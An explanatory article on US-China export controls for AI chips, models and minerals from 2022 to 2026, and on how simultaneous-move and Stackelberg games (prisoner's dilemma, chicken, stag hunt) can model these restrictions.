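# Game-theoretic models of US-China technology restrictions in AI: simultaneous-move and leader-follower games

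## The restrictions and the game theory needed to model them

The United States and China each limit the other's access to the inputs to artificial intelligence. Washington restricts exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In 2026 it extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries and, for about three weeks, to two of the most capable American AI models. Beijing restricts exports of minerals that chipmakers and other manufacturers depend on. It also limits how many American chips its own companies may import, which is harder to model.

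The consequences of each government's policy depend on what the other does. A chip ban may lead only to some lost sales, or it may also prompt a cutoff of rare earths. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, and it offers two simple models. In a normal-form game, both powers choose at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one power commits to a move and the other observes it and responds. The same preferences can lead to different outcomes in the two games, so it matters when each power moved and whether it could reverse its move.

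### Controls and countermoves, 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading supplier, then designed chips for China that escaped the rule because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped data-transfer speed as a criterion, which brought those chips under the controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the long-term trend since 2022 as clear and the path as one of "fits and starts".

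China first responded with a legal challenge, filing a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022 that argued the controls broke trade rules. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) similarly argues that chips and AI models that are commercial or dual-use (having both civilian and military uses) fall outside the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. But a complaint withholds nothing from the other side, so it does not count as a move in a model of restrictions.

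China's mineral export controls are moves in the game. A 2024 announcement by its Commerce Ministry had two clauses. The first barred dual-use exports to American military users, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that it has stayed in force. The second, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), in principle barred exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and brought stricter checks on graphite.

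In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers and covered the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. This is often called the rescission, but as Morrison Foerster points out, most of the rule formally remained in the regulations until November 2026, and in the meantime companies were unsure which parts still applied.

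In April 2025, the United States halted AI chip exports to China, including the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within American limits. It let H20 sales resume three months later, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That same April, China began to require licenses for exports of several rare earths, and the supply disruptions threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, calls the Chinese licenses retaliation, which seems right. But it would be a mistake to read them as a response to the chip controls alone, because a tariff war was also under way that month.

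The events of autumn 2025 form a cleaner sequence. On September 30 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its controls on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. In October China greatly widened its rare-earth controls and added controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and in November each side suspended its newest measures for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) records the US suspension, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) records China's.

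### 2026: chips that Washington would sell and Beijing would not admit

In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy on selling China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running AI models. Instead of presuming it would deny license applications, it agreed to review them case by case. Large imports did not follow, which suggests that access to American chips is not simply something China wants and America withholds.

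Beijing at first held back purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. In July, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that leading firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance would be allowed to buy limited numbers. Each had to state how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as a temporary measure to relieve a bottleneck in training AI models, with self-sufficiency still the goal. The first deliveries arrived in August under individual import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

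*Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026), from the Russian trade publication CNews, reports that by early November hundreds of thousands of H200s sat idle in Hong Kong because they lacked Beijing's permission. That number is uncertain. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of this chip generation to China for the third quarter, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, so the larger figure would require earlier shipments or much lower prices. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so however many chips were there legally had already cleared Washington's controls, and the remaining barrier was Chinese. In mid-November, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped all shipments of these chips to China.

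An import limit like this denies the United States revenue but not technology or inputs, and it protects demand for Chinese-made chips. It looks more like part of China's effort to replace American products than a restriction on the United States, so listing it under "China restricts" in a payoff table will misdescribe what China gains from it.

The American order of June 2026 on AI models raises a different difficulty, because it was not aimed at China in particular and users in allied countries lost access too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department required Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models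 off for everyone until July 1. The order shows that Washington can restrict models as well as hardware.

In August Beijing announced countermeasures against what it described as a series of American restrictions on Chinese companies. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) lists tighter export controls on drones and their key components, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and the addition of six American entities to a countermeasure list. Little of this concerns AI directly, and a reply need not come in the same industry as the move that provoked it.

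### Where things stood in December 2026

On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi were due to talk in Shenzhen, BIS filed its most far-reaching rule of the year. The rule closes a gap in the older controls that let Chinese companies rent time on chips in countries such as Malaysia when they could not import the same chips. Exporters now need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of chip speed. An H200 rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, a small data center by current standards. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes many American-owned users. Data centers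 already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

China's Commerce Ministry objected the next day. It said it would take countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the November 19 talks as a warm meeting of about an hour that left AI chips and export controls in dispute. The main concrete results came from the leaders' earlier meetings that year: a $30 billion tariff-reduction framework, better communication about AI risks, and an extension of the 2025 truce to January 10, 2027. According to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the Chinese account of the November meeting mentions an action plan for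 "strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI, but gives no details. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal among the issues most likely to test the truce.

| Measure | Imposed by | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | US | In force since October 2022 | Ganglani |
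| Licenses for remote access and for chips to five more countries | US | In force since November 19; public comments open until January 19, 2027 | Morrison Foerster |
| Affiliates Rule | US | Suspended until January 10, 2027 | BIS |
| Rare-earth expansion of October 2025 | China | Suspended until January 10, 2027 | AsiaOne |
| Bar on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | China | Suspended until January 27, 2027 | Xinhua |
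| Bar on dual-use exports to US military users | China | In force | Global Times |

China's suspension of its ban on gallium and related materials outlasts the truce by 17 days. Whether or not Beijing planned this, it will be able to see what Washington does on January 10 before deciding whether to reinstate the ban.

### Players, moves and payoffs

To turn such a history into a game, a modeler has to name the players, list the moves open to each, and give each player a payoff for every combination of moves. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player overall. A government's payoff might reflect company revenue, military advantage, the next election and the risk of a wider conflict. It is a sum of money only if the modeler decides that only money matters.

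Most simple models have two players, "the United States" and "China", each with a single set of preferences, which is a significant simplification. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis quoted by China Money Network, says that officials in Beijing see divisions inside the administration behind the latest curbs and therefore value their line to Trump personally. If they are right, the American player's preferences are partly the result of another game in Washington. A two-player model can still be useful, but its payoffs then describe whoever controls the policy at the time.

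The basic ideas are easier to see in an example without politics. A bakery supplies a café with bread. The bakery chooses between good and cheap flour, and the café chooses between a large and a small order. The payoffs below are invented and range from 1 for a player's worst outcome to 4 for its best. Each cell gives the bakery's payoff first and the café's second.

| | Café: large order | Café: small order |
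|---|---|---|
| Bakery: good flour | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Bakery: cheap flour | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose first that the café and the bakery choose at the same time, so the café has to order before it can find out which flour the bakery bought. A player's best reply is the move that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other does. Cheap flour is the bakery's best reply to a large order, where it gives the bakery 4 instead of 3, and to a small order, where it gives 2 instead of 1. Cheap flour is therefore a dominant strategy for the bakery, meaning that it does better than the alternatives whatever the other player does.

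The café has no dominant strategy. It does better ordering large if the flour is good (4 against 3) and small if the flour is cheap (2 against 1). But it can predict from the bakery's payoffs that the bakery will use cheap flour, so it orders small.

Cheap flour with a small order is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves in which neither player gains by changing its own move alone. Checking each cell finds all such combinations, and this table has only one. If the flour is good and the order is large, the bakery would switch to cheap flour. If the flour is cheap and the order is large, the café would cut its order. If the flour is good and the order is small, both would want to change. Other tables have two such cells, or none, but John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random between moves.

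An equilibrium can be worse for both players than another outcome. Here each player gets 2, but good flour and a large order would give them 3 and 4. They cannot reach that outcome by choosing separately, because the bakery would always be tempted to economize on flour.

### The same table, played in sequence

The bakery now chooses first, and the café sees the flour before it orders. The table stays the same. We solve a game like this by backward induction, working out what the last player would do in each situation and then doing the same for the player before.

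The café decides last. If it sees good flour, it places a large order and the bakery gets 3. If it sees cheap flour, it places a small order and the bakery gets 2. The bakery can foresee both replies, so it buys good flour to get 3 rather than 2. The payoffs rise from 2 each to 3 for the bakery and 4 for the café.

This works only if the bakery's choice is a commitment, a move it cannot take back once the café has replied. Suppose the bakery could show the café a sack of good flour, collect the large order and then secretly bake with the cheap kind. It would get 4 instead of 3 by doing so. The café can foresee this, so it would order small, and each would get 2. The bakery can commit by buying a year's supply of good flour that the mill will not take back, but a mere promise to use good flour would not change the café's order.

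Moving first does not help every player. If the café commits to its order first, the bakery uses cheap flour either way, so the café gets 1 from a large order and 2 from a small one. It places a small order, and the result is the same as in the simultaneous game. The café would do much better as the follower, earning 4.

A follower's strategy is a plan that gives a reply to each move the leader might make. When two powers each choose whether to restrict technology, there are four such plans, or reply patterns: always restrict, never restrict, match the other's move, or do the opposite. Most of a simple model's predictions about the rivalry follow from which pattern each power has.

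A Stackelberg leader needs a move that its rival can observe and that it cannot take back. Export rules meet the first condition because governments publish them, but they fall short of the second. Washington gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule within about four months and reversed its H20 halt within three, and both governments have lately been extending their suspensions by about two months at a time.

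### When a ranking is enough

The numbers in the bakery table are ordinal, meaning they rank the outcomes for each player but don't measure how strongly the player prefers one to another. Every step above would still work if the bakery's 4 were 400, because each step depends only on which of two numbers is larger. Ordinal payoffs are therefore enough for finding best replies, dominant strategies and equilibria in which nobody randomizes. They are also enough for backward induction, as long as chance plays no part.

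They stop being enough once a player has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. Suppose the café cannot see the flour but thinks that the bakery has bought the good kind with probability *p*. Write *x* for the café's payoff when it orders large and the flour turns out to be cheap. The café's average payoff is

- from a large order: 4*p* + *x*(1 − *p*)
- from a small order: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

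The large order is better when *p* is greater than (2 − *x*)/(3 − *x*). With *x* = 1, as in the table, the café orders large if it thinks good flour is more likely than not. If a large delivery of bad bread could ruin the café, *x* might instead be −7. The four outcomes keep the same ranking, but the café now has to be more than 90 percent sure of good flour before it orders large. Payoffs are called cardinal when their sizes matter in this way.

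Even cardinal payoffs have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying all the café's payoffs by ten, or adding five to each, leaves the threshold for *p* unchanged, because it depends only on the ratios of the differences between payoffs. So a 3 for the bakery can't be directly compared with a 3 for the café. Adding the two powers' payoffs to find the best joint outcome likewise requires a further assumption about how to compare them.

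This makes some questions about the technology rivalry easier to answer than others. An informed person can at least argue for an answer to whether Washington would rather have both sides open or both sides restricting, because that only requires ranking the two outcomes. Other questions depend on how much better or worse one outcome is than another: whether the fear of losing rare earths in two years is enough to hold back a chip ban today, how strict a ban should be, and how sure Beijing has to be of a concession before it makes one of its own. To answer those, a modeler has to put lost chip sales, military risk and idle car factories on a single scale, and someone using a different scale may well reach a different answer.

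## Setting out the payoffs and solving the simultaneous game

Published models of the AI rivalry differ on who the players are, which policies count as moves, and whether a country cares only about its own position or also about its rival's. These differences explain part of the disagreement over whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or a more hopeful game.

### Players, measures and scales

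Export controls are acts of government, so states are the natural players. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also use states as players, but they model the decision of how fast to develop AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. They assume that governments steer their companies. This assumption is strong for AI development but mild for exports, because a company can't legally ship a controlled chip without a license. Companies do sometimes restrict access on their own. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, cite OpenAI's exclusion of Chinese users, which they attribute to its chief executive, Sam Altman. A model with only states as players has to take such decisions as given.

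A restriction here is any measure that limits the rival's access to AI-related technology or inputs. On the American side, this includes both hardware and AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that dropping the AI Diffusion Rule left its legal authority intact, including the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Washington can therefore start restricting again at short notice.

The baseline needs to be defined as carefully as the list of measures. "Not restrict" could mean removing every control imposed since October 2022, or leaving those in place and adding nothing. The official who decided in 2026 whether to regulate chip rental was choosing only whether to add a control. Payoffs estimated for one baseline can't be reused for the other, because someone can believe that the benefits of the 2022 controls outweighed the harms but that the benefits of one more control would not.

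Real policies also fall between the two moves. The looser January 2026 policy on H200-class chips still required a license and, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), applied only to eligible users in China and Macau. President Trump had announced the month before that the government would take 25 percent of the sales. The modeler has to decide whether to count this policy as "restrict" or "not restrict." A game with two moves can show whether a power would restrict at all, but not how strictly.

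Finally, a country may care about its technological lead as well as its own welfare. *Great Power Competition, Technology Substitution and Industrial Policy Coopetition* (2025) presents a two-country model of industrial policy that adds up gains from innovation, trade, national security and the technology gap between the countries. In its simulations, the gap has a weight of 42 out of 100 for the United States and 44 for China, while security has weights of only 2 and 1, so the military benefits of a chip control would add little to either country's payoff. The security weights are based on military spending as a share of the economy, which seems a poor measure of how much either government cares about military AI.

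### Restricting is different from racing

American policy has combined restricting, which lowers the rival's capability, with racing, which raises one's own. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes an offensive part that promotes American companies' pursuit of advanced AI and a defensive part aimed at slowing China down with export controls. The US government's AI Action Plan likewise supports wider access to computing power and calls for stronger enforcement of chip controls.

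But a power can race without restricting its rival, and vice versa. Washington could subsidize data centers and also sell chips to China, and the sales would help pay for American development. It could also ban chip exports while slowing its own AI companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. The loosening is good evidence that Washington restricted less, but weak evidence about whether it was racing, because a government that wanted its chip industry to grow as fast as possible might have made the same decision.

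Some formal models also merge the two. In the industrial-policy model above, "compete" covers both subsidies and technology restrictions. The model's probability of retaliation, 0.74, comes from data on how often one large economy answers another's subsidy with its own. That is weak evidence of how often governments answer an export control with an export control. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes closer to a game of restrictions. In its simplest US-China model, mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but each power's best choice is to sabotage the other.

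Racing to build AI and restricting chip exports do different kinds of damage. If both powers rush to build very capable AI, an accident could ruin both, whichever of them caused it. A chip ban doesn't directly create that shared danger, but it reduces trade and could lead to a wider conflict. A conclusion about racing therefore can't be applied to export controls without checking whether the payoffs have the same structure.

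### A payoff template

Three numbers are enough to describe one power's payoffs in a game of restrictions. The template and numerical examples below are illustrative and don't come from a published model.

| Outcome | Payoff to one power |
|---|---|
| Neither restricts | 0 |
| Only this power restricts | *d* |
| Only its rival restricts | −*h* |
| Both restrict | *d* − *h* + *e* |

Here *d* is the power's net gain from restricting when the rival stays open, *h* is the harm it suffers when the rival restricts, and *e* is any extra gain or loss when both restrict. The values of *d*, *h* and *e* may differ between the two powers.

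The template can represent any set of payoffs. Each power has four payoffs in a two-move game, and since payoffs have no natural zero, the modeler can set one of them to 0 and describe the rest with three numbers. Subtracting the payoff for mutual openness from all four entries of a published table lets the modeler read off *d* and *h*, and whatever is left over in the last cell is *e*. The controversial claims are all about the values of *d*, *h* and *e*, each of which has its own evidence.

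For the United States, the main gain in *d* is security, because Chinese military and intelligence agencies get less capable AI or get it later. The main cost is lost sales. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a report that export restrictions would cut Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in a single quarter. The national loss is smaller if other customers would buy the same chips, and larger if Chinese buyers permanently remove American parts from their products ("design-out"). Lost revenue could also reduce research, though a Center for Strategic and International Studies study cited in the same work found no negative effect on innovation across thirty firms. For China, *d* includes the bargaining power gained by withholding minerals, minus the lost exports and the customers who find other suppliers.

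China's *h* is the damage that American controls do to its AI industry. The controls raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), but Chinese developers adapted. DeepSeek relied on the H800, one of Nvidia's export-compliant chips, for its V3 and R1 models. A Brookings article argues that the controls may even be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. If so, China's *h* and the security gain in America's *d* are both small, because the same adaptation reduces them. America's *h* is mostly disrupted production in factories that need Chinese minerals.

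The extra term *e* is the hardest to estimate, and many informal arguments leave it out. It is zero if the effects of the two restrictions simply add up. It is positive if a government loses less or gains more by restricting once its rival has done so. Allies may accept a countermeasure that they would have condemned as a first move, and a government that fails to respond may suffer politically at home. It is negative if each restriction makes the other more damaging. A chipmaker that loses its Chinese customers and its Chinese minerals in the same year, for example, has less money to find minerals elsewhere. Together, the restrictions might also set off a wider conflict that neither would have caused alone.

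### Four ways to reply

Suppose the rival leaves access open. Restricting gives *d* and not restricting gives 0, so the best reply is to restrict if *d* is positive. If the rival restricts, restricting gives *d* − *h* + *e* and not restricting gives −*h*. The −*h* appears on both sides and cancels, so the best reply is to restrict if *d* + *e* is positive. The signs of these two numbers determine the reply pattern. (Ties, where one of them is exactly zero, are left aside.)

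| *d* | *d* + *e* | Reply pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Always restrict |
| Negative | Negative | Never restrict |
| Negative | Positive | Match the rival's move |
| Positive | Negative | Do the opposite |

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) calls these two quantities "greed" (*d*) and "fear" (*d* + *e*). The names are a little misleading here, since *d* is above zero for Washington mostly because it worries about Chinese military power.

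The term *h* drops out because each power takes the other's move as given. However badly a rare-earth cutoff would hurt American factories, it gives Washington no reason to hold back in this game, since China's choice doesn't depend on whether the United States sells it chips. A threat can deter only if the rival's move depends on one's own, which requires the powers to move in sequence or play the game repeatedly. In a simultaneous game, *h* affects how much the two powers regret the result.

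The four games below are symmetric, meaning that both powers have the same *d*, *h* and *e*. The payoff columns show what one power gets in each outcome.

| Game | *d*, *h*, *e* | Neither restricts | Only this power | Only the rival | Both restrict | Equilibria without randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2, 5, 0 | 0 | 2 | −5 | −3 | Both restrict |
| Deadlock | 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | Both restrict |
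| Chicken | 2, 5, −4 | 0 | 2 | −5 | −7 | Either power restricts alone |
| Stag hunt | −1, 5, 3 | 0 | −1 | −5 | −3 | Neither restricts; both restrict |

If neither power ever wanted to restrict, as when *d* = −1 and *e* = 0, mutual openness would be the only equilibrium and there would be little to analyze.

### Prisoner's dilemma and deadlock

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the first experiment with the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, he wanted to make the idea accessible to psychologists. In the story, each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if both stay silent than if both confess.

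The table below shows the full payoffs for two powers when *d* = 2, *h* = 5 and *e* = 0. Each cell lists the American payoff first.

| | China: not restrict | China: restrict |
|---|---|---|
| US: not restrict | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| US: restrict | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

If China is open, restricting raises the American payoff from 0 to 2. If China restricts, restricting raises the American payoff from −5 to −3. The same holds for China, so both restrict and each gets −3, although both would prefer the 0 they would get from mutual openness. Mutual restriction is therefore wasteful by each power's own standards, and showing this doesn't require comparing or adding their payoffs.

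Deadlock differs only in *h*, which falls from 5 to 1. Each power still restricts regardless of what the other does, but now gets 1, which is better than the 0 it would get from mutual openness. Each considers the security gain worth more than the harm it suffers in return, so dropping both sets of controls would make both worse off. In general, a power that always restricts prefers mutual openness if *h* is greater than *d* + *e*, and mutual restriction if *h* is smaller.

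In both games, an observer sees two powers restrict each other and neither give way unilaterally. Telling the games apart requires knowing how much the restrictions hurt or seeing what each side will trade. The truce of November 2025 is some evidence against deadlock over the newest measures, because the two powers would have had little reason to suspend them if both preferred having them in force together. The older American chip controls were not part of the exchange, so they may be closer to deadlock, at least for Washington. This evidence is imperfect because tariffs were part of the same negotiations, and either side may have given way on one issue to gain on another.

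### Chicken and the mixed equilibrium

In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other or toward a cliff, and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, both die. A game of restrictions has this structure when each power wants to restrict an open rival but would rather tolerate the rival's restriction than have both restrict. With *e* = −4, each power loses 7 if both restrict and 5 if only its rival does.

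The game has two equilibria in which neither power randomizes: the United States restricts and China does not, or the reverse. Each power prefers the equilibrium in which it alone restricts. The payoffs don't determine which of the two will occur, and if both powers restrict in pursuit of the one they prefer, they end up in the worst cell.

Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each power chooses at random. To find it, suppose the rival restricts with probability *q*. The average payoffs are

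- from restricting: (1 − *q*)*d* + *q*(*d* − *h* + *e*) = *d* − *qh* + *qe*
- from not restricting: −*qh*

Restricting is better by *d* + *qe*. Setting this to zero gives *q* = −*d*/*e*, which for chicken is 2/4 = 1/2. When each power restricts with probability one half, neither can improve by changing its own odds. Each of the four outcomes, including mutual restriction, then occurs a quarter of the time, and each power's average payoff is −2.5. Alternating between the two other equilibria would give each an average of −1.5.

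In the economist John Harsanyi's interpretation of mixed strategies, neither power knows the other's payoffs exactly. Each has definite reasons for its choice, but they depend on private matters such as stockpiles or internal disputes, so the choice looks random to its rival. This is more plausible than governments setting export policy at random.

Oddly, the formula makes each power's probability of restricting depend on the other power's payoffs, because that probability has to leave the other power indifferent. If mutual restriction became more harmful to China alone, China's probability would stay the same and America's would fall. If it became more harmful to both, both would restrict less often. Clifton's example of chicken, converted to the template, has *d* = 1 and *e* = −10, so each side restricts only one time in ten, and both restrict one time in a hundred.

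The same rivalry can be modeled as more than one game. Löchel and Tang (2024) treat economic relations between the United States and China as a repeated prisoner's dilemma and military relations as a sequential game of chicken. Technology restrictions fall between economic and military relations, and neither game fits them neatly.

### The stag hunt and risk dominance

The name "stag hunt" comes from a story in Rousseau in which hunters must work together to catch a stag, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the others chase rabbits goes hungry. In a game of restrictions, mutual openness corresponds to the stag. With *d* = −1, a power that restricts an open rival loses more than it gains, so if both powers are open, neither wants to change. With *d* + *e* = 2, a power whose rival restricts does better by restricting too. Mutual restriction is therefore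 also an equilibrium, even though it leaves each power with −3 instead of 0.

Each power has to choose without knowing what the other will do, and a power that stays open alone loses 5, so mutual openness is not guaranteed. If *q* is the probability that the rival restricts, the expected gain from restricting rather than staying open is *d* + *qe*. With these numbers it is −1 + 3*q*, so restricting is the better choice when *q* exceeds one third.

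In a symmetric game with two moves, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its move is the better choice for a player who thinks the rival equally likely to make either move. Here, restricting is the better choice whenever the probability that the rival restricts is above one third, so mutual restriction is risk-dominant. The general test, which also works when the players' payoffs differ, multiplies the two players' losses from deviating alone from each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Each power loses 1 by deviating from mutual openness and 2 by deviating from mutual restriction, so the products are 1 for openness and 4 for restriction.

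Theorists disagree about whether to expect players to end up there. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced the concept in 1988, at first held that rational players in a stag hunt would choose the equilibrium that is better for both. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and made risk dominance the criterion. His later view seems the safer guide for a rivalry with so little trust.

Babic and Wong argue that AI competition between the United States and China is a stag hunt. They start from the decision to allow H200 sales, and mention cheaper electronics for American households and the leverage that comes from global dependence on American technology. These are reasons to think that *d* is negative. A stag hunt also requires *d* + *e* to be positive, so that each power would restrict if the other did, but they say much less about this. If *d* + *e* were negative too, each power would stay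 open whatever the other did, and there would be no trust problem to solve. Much of the cooperation they have in mind also concerns preventing accidents and misunderstandings rather than who may buy which chips.

### Why models of racing find stag hunts

The case for a stag hunt is stronger in models of racing, and the model by Abraham and colleagues shows why. In it, each of two countries develops advanced AI at a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the danger this creates.

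Write *g* for (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the average benefit of the better odds that come from accelerating alone. Converting their table, with "accelerate" in place of "restrict", gives

- *d* = *g* − *c*
- *h* = *g* + *c*
- *e* = *c*

Since *d* + *e* = *g* is always positive, a country always accelerates if its rival does. It accelerates against a cautious rival only if *g* exceeds *c*, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise the game is a stag hunt, as the paper reports. With *g* = 2 and *c* = 3, the formulas reproduce the stag hunt in the table above.

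In this model, *e* is positive because the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival is already accelerating adds no risk by joining in. Export controls have no obvious equivalent, since a second restriction usually does additional damage. Calling the chip rivalry a stag hunt therefore requires another source for a large positive *e*, such as domestic pressure to retaliate, and an estimate of its size.

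Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all tasks. They call the game a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, but their printed table makes cooperating better whatever the rival does. A state that cooperates gets 10 if its rival cooperates and 2 if its rival defects, while a state that defects gets 0 and 1 respectively. Swapping the two payoffs in each cell where one state cooperates and the other defects gives the game they describe. With that correction, a state does better by cooperating if the chance that its rival will cooperate is above one in nine.

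They also argue that the confidence a state needs falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, so even imperfect verification could be enough. This holds for the model above, where the required confidence is *g*/*c* and a greater shared danger lowers it, but it need not hold for restrictions. If *h* in the stag hunt rises from 5 to 10, the payoff from mutual restriction falls from −3 to −8 and the gap grows from 3 to 8. But *h* has no effect on the best reply, so a power must still be two-thirds confident. More painful restrictions give both powers more reason to want openness but don't make it safer to go first.

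A concern for relative gains can also turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each power subtracts from its own payoff a fraction *w* of the rival's. In a symmetric game this changes *d* to *d* + *wh*, because hurting the rival now counts as a benefit. It also changes *h* to *h* + *wd* and *e* to (1 − *w*)*e*. In the stag hunt, *d* becomes −1 + 5*w*, which is positive once *w* exceeds one fifth. For any *w* between one fifth and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and two powers that would trade if each considered only its own welfare stop trading. A modeler who adds such a term should check that the security gain in *d* doesn't already include it, since much of the value of slowing a military rival is relative.

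### When the two powers reply differently

Washington and Beijing may have different reply patterns, because they depend on each other unequally and their politics differ. The table gives the pure-strategy equilibria for every pair of patterns.

| | China: always | China: never | China: match | China: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: always | Both restrict | US alone | Both restrict | US alone |
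| US: never | China alone | Neither | Neither | China alone |
| US: match | Both restrict | Neither | Neither, or both | None |
| US: opposite | China alone | US alone | None | US alone, or China alone |

In two cells, one power wants to match the other's move and the other wants to do the opposite. At least one of them always wants to change its move, so the only equilibrium is mixed. Mutual restriction is an equilibrium in four cells, so seeing both powers restrict does not show that both would restrict whatever the other did.

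To illustrate one of those four cells, let the United States have *d* = 2, *h* = 4 and *e* = 0, so that it always restricts. Let China have *d* = −1, *h* = 5 and *e* = 3, so that it matches.

| | China: not restrict | China: restrict |
|---|---|---|
| US: not restrict | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| US: restrict | 2, −5 | −2, −3 |

The United States gains 2 by restricting in either column. China can predict this and restricts as well, since −3 is better than −5. The only equilibrium gives the United States −2 and China −3, and both would prefer mutual openness.

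An agreement to stay open has to restrain only the United States in this game, whereas in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma it would have to restrain both powers. China would stay open without any penalty for cheating, as long as it was confident enough that the United States would too. Chinese promises would accomplish little, because the United States would restrict even if China stayed open. A reader who thinks China would withhold its minerals regardless, while the United States mostly reacts, can swap the two roles, and the agreement would then have to restrain China instead.

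The American *h* affects whether an agreement is possible. If it were 1 instead of 4, both countries would still restrict, but the United States would get 1 from mutual restriction and would want to keep it. China would still get −3 and would have to offer something outside the game, such as purchases or tariff cuts, for the United States to agree to end it.

In this pattern, the stronger side can also be the one that holds back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race toward superintelligence or pause. For each state, it calculates how severe a loss of control over the AI would have to be for that state to pause, first if the rival pauses and then if the rival races. These two thresholds serve the same purpose as the signs of *d* and *d* + *e*. In one of the paper's four situations, the leading state pauses because it fears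 catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the lagging state races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The leader's restraint depends on that shared fear of catastrophe, so the result gives no reason to expect the power with the better chips to be the one that keeps selling them.

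## Checking the published payoff tables

To check a published payoff table by hand, a reader can find out what each move stands for and where the numbers come from, see whether the payoffs are ordered as the named game requires, and look for equilibria cell by cell. Some tables, such as Katzke and Futerman's, contain misprints. A correctly printed table can also fail to match the argument around it, which is harder to notice.

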